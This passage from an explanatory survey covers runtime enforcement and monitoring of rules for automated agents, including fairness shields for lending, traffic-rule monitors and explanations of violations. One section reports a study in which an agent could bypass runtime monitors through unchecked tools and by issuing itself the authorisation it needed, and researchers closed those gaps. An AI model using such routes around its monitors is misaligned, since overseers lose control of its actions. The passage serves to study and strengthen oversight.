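|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $b$ | approve | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| From $b$ | deny | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| From $a$ | approve | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
| From $a$ | deny | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

If the last applicant is from $b$, the shield must approve the loan, no matter how poor the application is. If the last applicant is from $a$, both decisions break the limit. The counts after nine applicants therefore have an infinite value, and a working shield would have acted earlier to avoid them.

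For example, the lender might have approved 3 of 5 applicants from $a$ and 1 of 3 from $b$, then denied a ninth applicant, who was from $b$. A shield would have reversed that denial, bringing group $b$ to 2 of 4 approved, and any decision on the tenth applicant would then stay within the limit. If the ninth applicant had come from $a$, the shield would have had to deny the loan. It would then have to deny the tenth applicant if they came from $a$ and approve them if they came from $b$.

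Suppose that eight applicants have been processed and that the two groups and the two recommendations are equally likely. If the ninth applicant is from $b$, the expected number of remaining reversals is 0 when the program recommends approval and 1 when it recommends denial. If the ninth applicant is from $a$, the tenth decision has a 50% chance of needing reversal, so the expected number is 0.5 after a recommended denial and 1.5 after a recommended approval. The average over the four cases is $(0 + 1 + 0.5 + 1.5)/4 = 0.75$ reversals.

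A shield always exists, because approving everyone or denying everyone leaves no gap. But an unusual order of applicants can force it to approve almost everyone or almost no one. If the first nine of the ten applicants come from $a$, the tenth might come from $b$, whose approval rate would then be either 0% or 100%. The shield must therefore have approved at most one of the nine, or at least eight. Cano and colleagues say that such orders are rare in most applications.

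### How the shields performed

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets, with five ways of training the decision program and limits between 0.05 and 0.2. Without a shield, the programs broke the limit on demographic parity in more than 40% of runs of 100 applicants, and the limit on equal opportunity in 65% of runs of 75 applicants. With a shield, they never broke either limit. Computing a shield took one or two seconds.

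The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. On German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute and a limit of 0.1, the shield reduced accuracy by 0.3% to 1.4% under demographic parity, but by 52% to 54% under equal opportunity. This is probably because equal opportunity counts only applicants who would repay, and the shield must act before that information is available. It therefore has to guard against many more sequences of applicants that could break the limit.

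A regulator may also want the limit to hold at the end of every quarter, over all decisions so far. Reusing the same shield each quarter doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 1 person from $a$ and 49 from $b$ apply in one quarter, and the lender denies them all. In the next quarter, 49 people from $a$ and 1 from $b$ apply, and the lender approves them all. The gap is zero in each quarter, but over both quarters the lender has approved 98% of group $a$ and 2% of group $b$. The limit is guaranteed to hold over all decisions if equal numbers from both groups apply in every quarter.

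Another design keeps each group's approval rate in a fixed band, such as 45% to 55%. If the rate is within the band in every period, it is also within the band overall, so the gap can never exceed the width of the band. A ten-point band needs at least ten applicants from each group per period, and the shield does not intervene if it can no longer get them. A third design recomputes the shield at the start of each period from all past counts. Cano and colleagues ran all three for ten periods of 50 applicants:

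| | Demographic parity: limit met | Conditions for the guarantee met | Equal opportunity: limit met | Conditions for the guarantee met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield every period | 95.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed band for each group | 83.1% | 43.8% | 56.4% | 4.1% |
| Recomputed every period | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49.8% |

The recomputed shield always met the limit in these tests, but it too cannot guarantee the limit after some histories. Suppose the limit is five points, and the lender has so far approved 1 of 2 people from $a$ and 49 of 98 from $b$. In the next period of 100, the first 99 applicants all come from $b$. If the last applicant also comes from $b$, the rate for $a$ stays at 50%, so the rate for $b$ must be between 45% and 55%. If the last applicant comes from $a$, the rate for $a$ becomes 33% or 67%, so the rate for $b$ must be at most 38% or at least 62%. No rate for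 $b$ works in both cases. (The paper gives this example with a limit of ten points, but a rate of about 42% for $b$ would then work.) When the shield cannot guarantee the limit, it stops intervening until the next period.

### The burden on late applicants

In the example with ten applicants, the last person from $b$ gets a loan because of earlier decisions about other people. Cano Córdoba describes the choice that leads to such cases, using a company that hires speakers of two languages, with a horizon of 50 candidates and a limit of 0.2. After 48 candidates, the company has accepted 12 of 24 speakers of language A and 17 of 24 speakers of language B, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. The 49th candidate speaks B, and the program recommends acceptance.

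If the shield rejects this candidate, the company can follow any recommendation about the last one. If it accepts, it must reject a last candidate who speaks B and accept one who speaks A. Suppose again that all reversals count equally and that both groups and both recommendations are equally likely. Rejecting the 49th candidate means one certain reversal, while accepting leaves a 50% chance of having to reverse the last recommendation. The shield therefore accepts and leaves the risk to the last candidate. Two people with identical applications can get different decisions because one applied a day later.

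Cano Córdoba addresses this by letting the penalty for rejection vary between candidates. If the 49th candidate is borderline and the penalty for rejecting them is small, the shield may reject them immediately to reduce the risk of rejecting an excellent candidate later. This protects strong candidates better than weak ones, but the experiments did not test it because they used constant penalties. Over several periods, the burden can also shift towards early applicants. The recomputed shield caused most of its loss of accuracy in the first periods, presumably because approval rates fluctuate less as the counts grow.

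For cases where a person makes the final decision, Cano Córdoba suggests using the shield to correct the program's recommendation before that person sees it. The guarantee would then cover only the recommendations, since the person could overrule them.

### Energy shields

A shield that acts only when the limit is near leaves most decisions alone and then takes full control. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) instead propose intervening at random, with a probability given by an *energy function* of the disparity. This probability is zero at a chosen disparity, the *pivot*, and rises as the disparity moves away from it in either direction. The shield allows any decision that would move the disparity towards the pivot. It reverses any other decision with the probability that the function gives for the current disparity.

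With the function $4x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the pivot, the shield reverses 4% of such decisions at a distance of 0.1, 16% at 0.2 and 36% at 0.3. With a steeper function, $1 - e^{-128x^2}$, it reverses 72% at 0.1.

The gap converges with probability 1 to a value that the designer can choose between the program's natural gap and the pivot. The earlier lending agent approves 68% of group $a$ and 50% of group $b$. For its gap to converge to zero, the energy function must equal $0.18/1.18$, or about 15%, at a gap of zero. The shield then reverses 15% of approvals in group $a$ and 15% of denials in group $b$, and both approval rates settle at 57.6%. The pivot has to lie below zero, because the shield never intervenes at the pivot. If the groups are equally large, the shield continues to randomly reverse about 9% of all decisions indefinitely.

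The short-run guarantee is a probability. Suppose the lender tolerates gaps between $L$ and $U$, and the gap converges to $\mu^*$. In the simplest version, which controls a single approval rate instead of a gap, the probability of being outside the tolerated range after $t$ decisions is at most

$$e^{-t(\mu^* - L)^2/32} + e^{-t(U - \mu^*)^2/32}.$$

With a margin of ten points on each side, this bound falls to 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. For two groups, it takes about five times as many decisions if the smaller group makes up a fifth of the applicants. Because the bound is loose for short sequences, Cano and colleagues calculate the exact probability for early decisions and use the bound only for later ones. Unlike the earlier shields, an energy shield can break the limit, so it is not strictly a hard constraint. Its long-run guarantee is a liveness property, so no finite record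 of decisions could show that the lender had broken it.

The paper compares energy shields with two of the earlier designs on 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 applicants in each run. These are the averages:

| | Energy shield | Same shield every period | Recomputed every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a third of the run | 4.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |
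| Gap at the end | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Decisions reversed | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but the comparison favours it because all three shields had to stay within 15 points and only the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points. A lender that only needs to stay within 15 points would do better with the recomputed shield, which reversed a quarter as many decisions. In a simpler test with a single approval rate, the earlier shields also met a strict target when given one, but they intervened more often than the energy shield.

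The long-run result assumes that the program's approval probabilities stay the same. For a single approval rate that drifts, Cano and colleagues prove only that a steep enough energy function keeps it within a range in the long run. They leave comparisons of more than two groups to future work.

### Unknown outcomes and the choice of horizon

Equal opportunity is harder to enforce during a sequence of decisions because it depends on who would repay. The 2024 shields assume that each applicant's true outcome becomes known soon after the decision. The experiments that found zero violations of equal opportunity used datasets that already contained every outcome, and the software stored at most one pending outcome at a time. A lender with three-year loans would have thousands pending, and it would never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Cano Córdoba acknowledges but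 does not solve a similar problem in hiring, where a company finds out whether someone is good at the job only after they have worked there for a while.

The result also depends on the horizon. In the hiring example, the company is over the limit after 48 candidates but can comply after 50. Cano Córdoba compares the ends of periods to "examination dates", and the gap may exceed the limit between them. With a short horizon, the shield intervenes more often to correct differences that are due to chance, while a long horizon lets real disparities last longer.

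Cano and colleagues reply that regulators usually check at fixed intervals, such as every quarter or year, so the designer can adopt the regulator's dates. Energy shields have no final date, but the designer must choose a *burn-in*, an initial period during which the limit does not apply. Some burn-in is unavoidable. After four applicants, for example, an approval rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so no shield could keep it between 60% and 70%. Cano and colleagues call the length of the burn-in both a technical and a value decision. A college, for instance, might wait two years before judging a new admissions process.

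Decisions can also change who applies later, as when a default lowers a borrower's credit score. The 2024 shields assume that the mix of applicants stays constant. Cano and colleagues say that the backward calculation could be adapted to a changing mix, but they have not worked out the details.

### Monitoring without intervening

A fairness monitor observes decisions as they are made and estimates how fair the policy is, without changing the decisions. It uses applicants' groups only for measurement, so it avoids the legal risk of reversing decisions because of race or sex. The monitor can calculate the gap between groups' recorded approval rates with simple arithmetic, but estimating the gap between their underlying approval probabilities, with a confidence interval, is harder.

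*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) presents such a monitor for an outside auditor, who sees each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. After every decision, the monitor updates an interval that contains the true gap with 95% probability. Each update takes a small fraction of a second on average.

However, the interval narrows very slowly. Successive applications may be related, because a loan granted today can affect who applies tomorrow. The calculation therefore needs an upper bound on the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting point no longer matters. In the simulated bank, this bound was about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps, the interval still covered every possible gap, from $-1$ to $1$. Henzinger and colleagues project that estimating demographic parity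 to within ten percentage points would take about a trillion observations. A simpler measure would take about four billion. It expresses each group's approved applications as a share of all applications, then takes the difference between the two shares.

If applicants were independent, a standard bound would give the same ten-point precision with fewer than 900 people from each group. Most of the difference comes from the pessimistic bound on the mixing time, since the number of observations required is proportional to it. Henzinger and colleagues expect large improvements from tighter bounds and from estimating approval rates directly instead of dividing one uncertain estimate by another. Their monitor assumes that the bank never changes its criteria, so a lender that retrains its model every month would have to restart the monitor each time.

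## How are violations detected and explained?

A lender can check for violations in simulation before it deploys its agent, in a predicted plan before the agent acts, and in the record of what the agent did. In simulation, no real applicant receives an illegal loan, but the tests cover only the situations that a person or program created. Checking a predicted plan can prevent a violation, unless the prediction is wrong. The record doesn't depend on predictions, but it omits anything that wasn't logged, and the borrower may have spent the money from an illegal loan before an auditor reads it.

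### Margins

*Signal temporal logic* deals with quantities that change over time, such as speed. It gives each trajectory a true-or-false result and a *margin*, which many papers call "robustness". A car driving at 47 km/h under a limit of 50 has a margin of 3. As Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ROMAN*, a positive margin means the trajectory satisfies the rule, a negative one means it breaks the rule, and the size shows by how much.

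The margin $\rho$ of a longer formula comes from the margins of its parts:

$$\rho(G\,\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(F\,\varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi).$$

Under the rule "always stay at or below 50 km/h", a car whose speed is 44, then 47, 52 and 49 km/h has margins of 6, 3, −2 and 1. The margin for the whole rule is the lowest of these, −2. Manas and colleagues consider margins useful for rules with a vague threshold, such as keeping a "sufficient" distance.

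Margins have limits. A formula about both speed and distance combines kilometres per hour with metres, so somebody has to choose a common scale. The identity rule has no natural margin, because the check either succeeds or fails. A margin based on position ignores movement, so a car 30 centimetres from a solid line has the same margin whether it is driving parallel to the line or drifting towards it.

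Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, use predictions to account for movement. For a predicate such as "the car is in the same lane as the truck", they generate many possible trajectories for the car and measure how often the predicate keeps its present value. They scale the result to between −1 and 1, and the sign shows whether the predicate is true now. Generating trajectories takes too long on the road, so a trained model estimates the result instead.

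### Warning before a breach

*Predictive monitoring* estimates the margin a trajectory will have once it is complete. Suppose an application became complete 24 days ago, and the lender expects a notice posted today to arrive in four days. The predicted margin under the 30-day rule is then two days. If 95% of past letters arrived no more than three days later than predicted, the monitor can't rule out a breach with 95% confidence, so it warns the lender, who can still send the notice by courier.

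Conformal prediction can supply the three-day error bound, as it supplied safety margins for robots. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) is part of this work. The bound fails if the new letters are unlike the old ones, for example during a postal strike. A cautious bound also causes more false alarms.

### Searching for violations in simulation

Ordinary simulated traffic may never produce the situation that leads to a violation. A search program can look for one by repeatedly changing a scenario and keeping the changes that reduce the margin. For the lender, it might start with a notice that arrives on day 26, then add a public holiday and a late reply from the identity service, which together delay the notice to day 31.

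Chi and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo driving software against 81 formulas based on Chinese traffic law. Their program, ROMAN, learned from 12,800 scenarios that an earlier tool had generated, and it gave more weight to violations that a language model had rated as severe and common. At crossings of two-way roads, its scenarios produced 6.41 violations on average, compared with 5.94 and 4.11 for two earlier tools. The first of those tools found no violations of three formulas and the second found none of eight, although ROMAN showed that these formulas could be violated. Failing to find a violation is therefore weak evidence that a system obeys a rule.

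Some of the violations may not be illegal. Chinese law permits a car to turn right at a red light if it obstructs nobody, but Chi and colleagues' formula for this provision requires the car to move off. A driver who waits for green would therefore violate the formula without breaking the law.

Searching for the worst case also doesn't show how often violations happen. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses margins to estimate their probability. In general, a splitting method restarts the simulation from the runs that came closest to a violation. If one run in ten comes within 5 km/h of the speed limit, one in ten of the runs restarted from there comes within 2 km/h, and one in ten of the runs restarted from that point exceeds the limit, the estimated probability of a violation is one in 1,000.

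### What driving scores leave out

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficSignBench*, tested 17 planners on 34 traffic signs, using 5,800 simulated scenes. Each scene makes one sign matter. For example, the shortest route to the destination might lead through a no-entry sign. The team also built versions of the planners with explicit constraints, such as braking hard before a stop line, and left the underlying models unchanged. These are the results for four of the planners:

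| Planner | Reaches the destination | Reaches it and obeys the sign | Both, with constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.4% | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | 73.7% | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1% | 5.9% | 67.3% |

CaRL reached its destination most often but had the lowest score when obeying the sign also counted. The ordinary planners had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores are unsurprising. The last column shows how much constraints can improve a planner never trained to obey signs. Training also helped PlanT-2, whose joint score rose to 72.3% after it learned from successful rule-following trajectories.

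The simulator gives the planners the signs present in each scene, so the results don't account for camera errors. Most scenes test only one rule, and none tests a rule that has no sign.

*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a national competition in China in which 20 automated driving systems drove real vehicles on real roads among virtual traffic. An onboard monitor compared the vehicles' movements with requirements derived from traffic law. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as ambulances and pedestrians on crossings, and 17 crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The 15 scenarios were designed to provoke violations, so these figures don't show how often the systems would break the law in everyday driving.

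A compliance rate can be high because a rule seldom applies, as with the recorded German drivers. Under the measure in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), a car that breaks a rule every time it applies still scores 95% if the rule applies in only five steps out of 100. The paper uses the measure only to compare planners in the same scenarios, where this problem matters much less.

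### What a useful explanation contains

Suppose the lender's monitor reports "identity rule: violated". An employee can do little with that. A more useful report would be:

> The agent approved application 4711 at 14:10 without a successful identity check, which the law requires before approval. The time of approval comes from the loan system. The identity service's log contains one check, which failed at 13:52. The agent could have ordered another check or passed the file to an employee.

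This gives the rule, the facts that triggered it, the source of each fact and the nearest lawful alternative. The sources matter because the finding may itself be wrong. If the identity service recorded a successful check under another application number, the lender needs to correct its records and not its agent. (The robot arm's audit log let researchers separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning in the same way.)

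A planner can sometimes compute a lawful alternative to a plan that breaks a rule. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) changes a trajectory that breaks a traffic rule into one that complies. Comparing the two trajectories shows what the vehicle should have done differently.

### Counterexamples

When a model checker finds that a system can break a rule, it returns a *counterexample*, a trajectory that leads from the starting state to the violation. For the lender whose computer approves all queued loans at midnight, the steps might be to order an identity check, queue the application while the check is running, and wait until midnight.

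In a real system, a counterexample lists the values of the system's variables at every step, and someone has to work out which values matter. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) calls counterexamples "lengthy and cryptic". *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool that highlights the faulty states and variables and names the inconsistent requirements.

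In a survey of 41 engineers at the car supplier Bosch, respondents reported difficulty understanding formal notation and interpreting the results. Thirteen engineers then compared raw counterexamples with explained ones, and most found the explained ones better and quicker to understand. The experiment had no control group, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### When no plan exists

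When a planner finds no plan, there is no trajectory to show as a counterexample. A *minimal unsolvable subset* can explain the failure instead. This is a set of requirements that no plan can satisfy together, although a plan can satisfy the rest if any one is dropped. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, pair it with the *minimal correction set*, a minimal group of requirements whose removal makes the task solvable.

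Suppose the identity check takes two days, and the employee who reviews large loans is away until tomorrow. The lender's agent has four requirements for an application:

- *Check*: check identity before approving (required by law).
- *Review*: have an employee review the file before any decision (required by the lender's written policy).
- *Approve*: approve the loan.
- *Today*: decide today, as the lender's advertising promises.

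The two minimal conflicts are {Check, Approve, Today} and {Review, Today}. A correction must remove at least one requirement from each, so the minimal corrections are {Today}, {Check, Review} and {Approve, Review}. The second is illegal, and the third means denying the loan today without a review, which helps nobody. The sensible choice is {Today}, which means breaking the advertising promise or, better, no longer making it.

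A planner doesn't distinguish laws from the other requirements. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool that treats goals, constraints and preferences alike in its computation, although a user can fix some of them in advance. The lender should fix its legal duties, because otherwise the tool may suggest dropping one.

Sometimes a single missing step explains why planning fails. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes a method for finding a subgoal that every plan needs but none can reach. For example, if an applicant's only passport has expired, the explanation could be that the service cannot confirm the applicant's identity, whatever else the agent does.

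### "Why not this plan?"

People often want to know why a planner didn't choose the plan they expected, and the same conflicts provide an answer. Suppose the agent plans to approve the loan in two days, after the check and the review, and a manager asks, "Why not decide today?" Removing "Today" from each conflict leaves {Check, Approve} and {Review}. This means that deciding today would rule out the review, as well as either the identity check or the approval.

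The manager might instead propose a whole plan, such as approving now, then sending the contract, and checking identity tomorrow. *RADAR-X* (2020) finds the actions in such a proposal that cannot all be part of a valid plan, and suggests a revised plan that keeps as many of the others as possible. Here it could keep the contract and the check but put the check first.

The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 members of the public to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, which had 224 minimal conflicts. One group chose questions from a list and received answers from templates. The other could ask questions in its own words, with a language model translating between the user and the software that computed the conflicts. The second group rated the explanations as more helpful, but its plans scored only slightly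 higher, averaging 20.8 out of 27 compared with 20.5. In a sample of 100 questions, the language model translated 91 correctly.

Both groups had explanations, so this experiment doesn't measure the value of having them. Eifler and Hoffmann compared their tool with and without explanations and found encouraging results, but their participants were six planning researchers. These two studies and the one at Bosch didn't include auditors or people affected by a real decision, who may need something different. For instance, a rejected applicant can't change the planner's requirements.

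### Verdicts with their evidence attached

A violation can depend on several kinds of fact. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) splits each clause into a spatial part (where people, goods and data may go), a temporal part (what must happen first, and by when) and a textual part (what documents contain).

For example, a helicopter flying under a protective medical marking may carry only medical supplies. The spatial monitor detects that the helicopter is about to cross the front line, the temporal monitor has a record that it still holds the marking, and the textual monitor finds ammunition in the free-text part of the cargo list. For the lender, a clause could allow applicants' health information to leave the lender's own servers only with their consent. Checking that clause would require the file's destination,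 its contents and any earlier consent.

Each monitor returns "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated". "Presumably" means the verdict is a guess, here based on a keyword search, not that the trajectory is unfinished. The combined verdict is the worst of the three monitors' verdicts and includes its *provenance*, a list of the monitors that determined it. The operator can refuse all presumed violations or send them to a person.

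The team designed nine attacks on the evacuation system. Each monitor alone let seven succeed, and the best pair let three. All three monitors together stopped every attack when the system also refused presumed violations. Attacks by outsiders might succeed more often, and rewording a document would defeat the keyword search.

In a closed-loop experiment, a scripted planner tried to evacuate a patient and deliver the patient's record as fast as possible, without knowing the rules on sharing records. The system tested each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it. Over 400 episodes:

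| | Without monitors | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Record delivered | 100% | 85.0% |

The monitors issued at least one refusal in 308 episodes, and the planner still made a lawful delivery in 80.5% of those. It used the provenance to decide what to do next, trying another hospital after a spatial refusal and requesting the missing authorisation after a temporal one. In the other 60 episodes, no permitted hospital was reachable, so failing to deliver was the correct result.

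The team then looked for ways around the monitors. Three tools could put a record on a forbidden server without triggering the spatial check, and the agent could issue itself the authorisation it needed. Kekatos and colleagues fixed both problems, the second by recording who issued each authorisation. They conclude that enforcement depends on covering every tool that can produce a forbidden effect, however good the clauses are. The lender's identity rule would also fail if the agent could write "identity checked" into the file itself.

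### Explaining an unfair rate

None of these methods works well for group fairness. Suppose an auditor finds that the lender approves 68% of group $a$ and 50% of group $b$. The evidence is the difference between the two rates, so the auditor can't point to any one denial as the decisive step. The auditor also can't name the lawful alternative for one applicant, because many sets of additional approvals would close the gap.

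*Attribution methods* divide the gap among the inputs of the scoring model. The best known uses the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let $v(S)$ be the gap when the model uses only the inputs in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs, the contribution of input $k$ is

$$\varphi_k = \sum_{S \not\ni k} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the change in the gap when $k$ is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the lender uses only income and postcode. The gap is 12 points with income alone, 8 with postcode alone, 18 with both and zero with neither. Income adds 12 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its contribution is 11. Postcode's contribution is 7.

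Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, calculate contributions to each group's rate separately and then subtract. For the lender, the result might be:

| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate without either input | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| Effect of income | +15 | +4 | 11 |
| Effect of postcode | +4 | −3 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 68% | 50% | 18 |

The separate columns help the lender decide what to do. Giving income less weight would narrow the gap but tend to lower both groups' approval rates. Giving postcode less weight would tend to lower group $a$'s rate and raise group $b$'s.

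The figures are averages, so they don't predict exactly what a change would do. For example, removing postcode would reduce the gap from 18 points to 12, a fall of six rather than seven. The number of input sets also doubles with each added input, reaching about a billion for 30 inputs. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note that Shapley values can give too much weight to irrelevant inputs, so the team compares five attribution methods and takes a majority vote. On US census data, age and working hours counted against women and marital status counted against men, according to most of the five methods.

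Even an accurate attribution doesn't show whether using an input is justified. Income may contribute most to the gap and still be a lawful basis for lending, while postcode may contribute less but be harder to defend. It also doesn't explain why the lender denied a particular applicant in group $b$ a loan. Sometimes nobody finds a clear explanation, as with the reversed bias of Amsterdam's welfare model.
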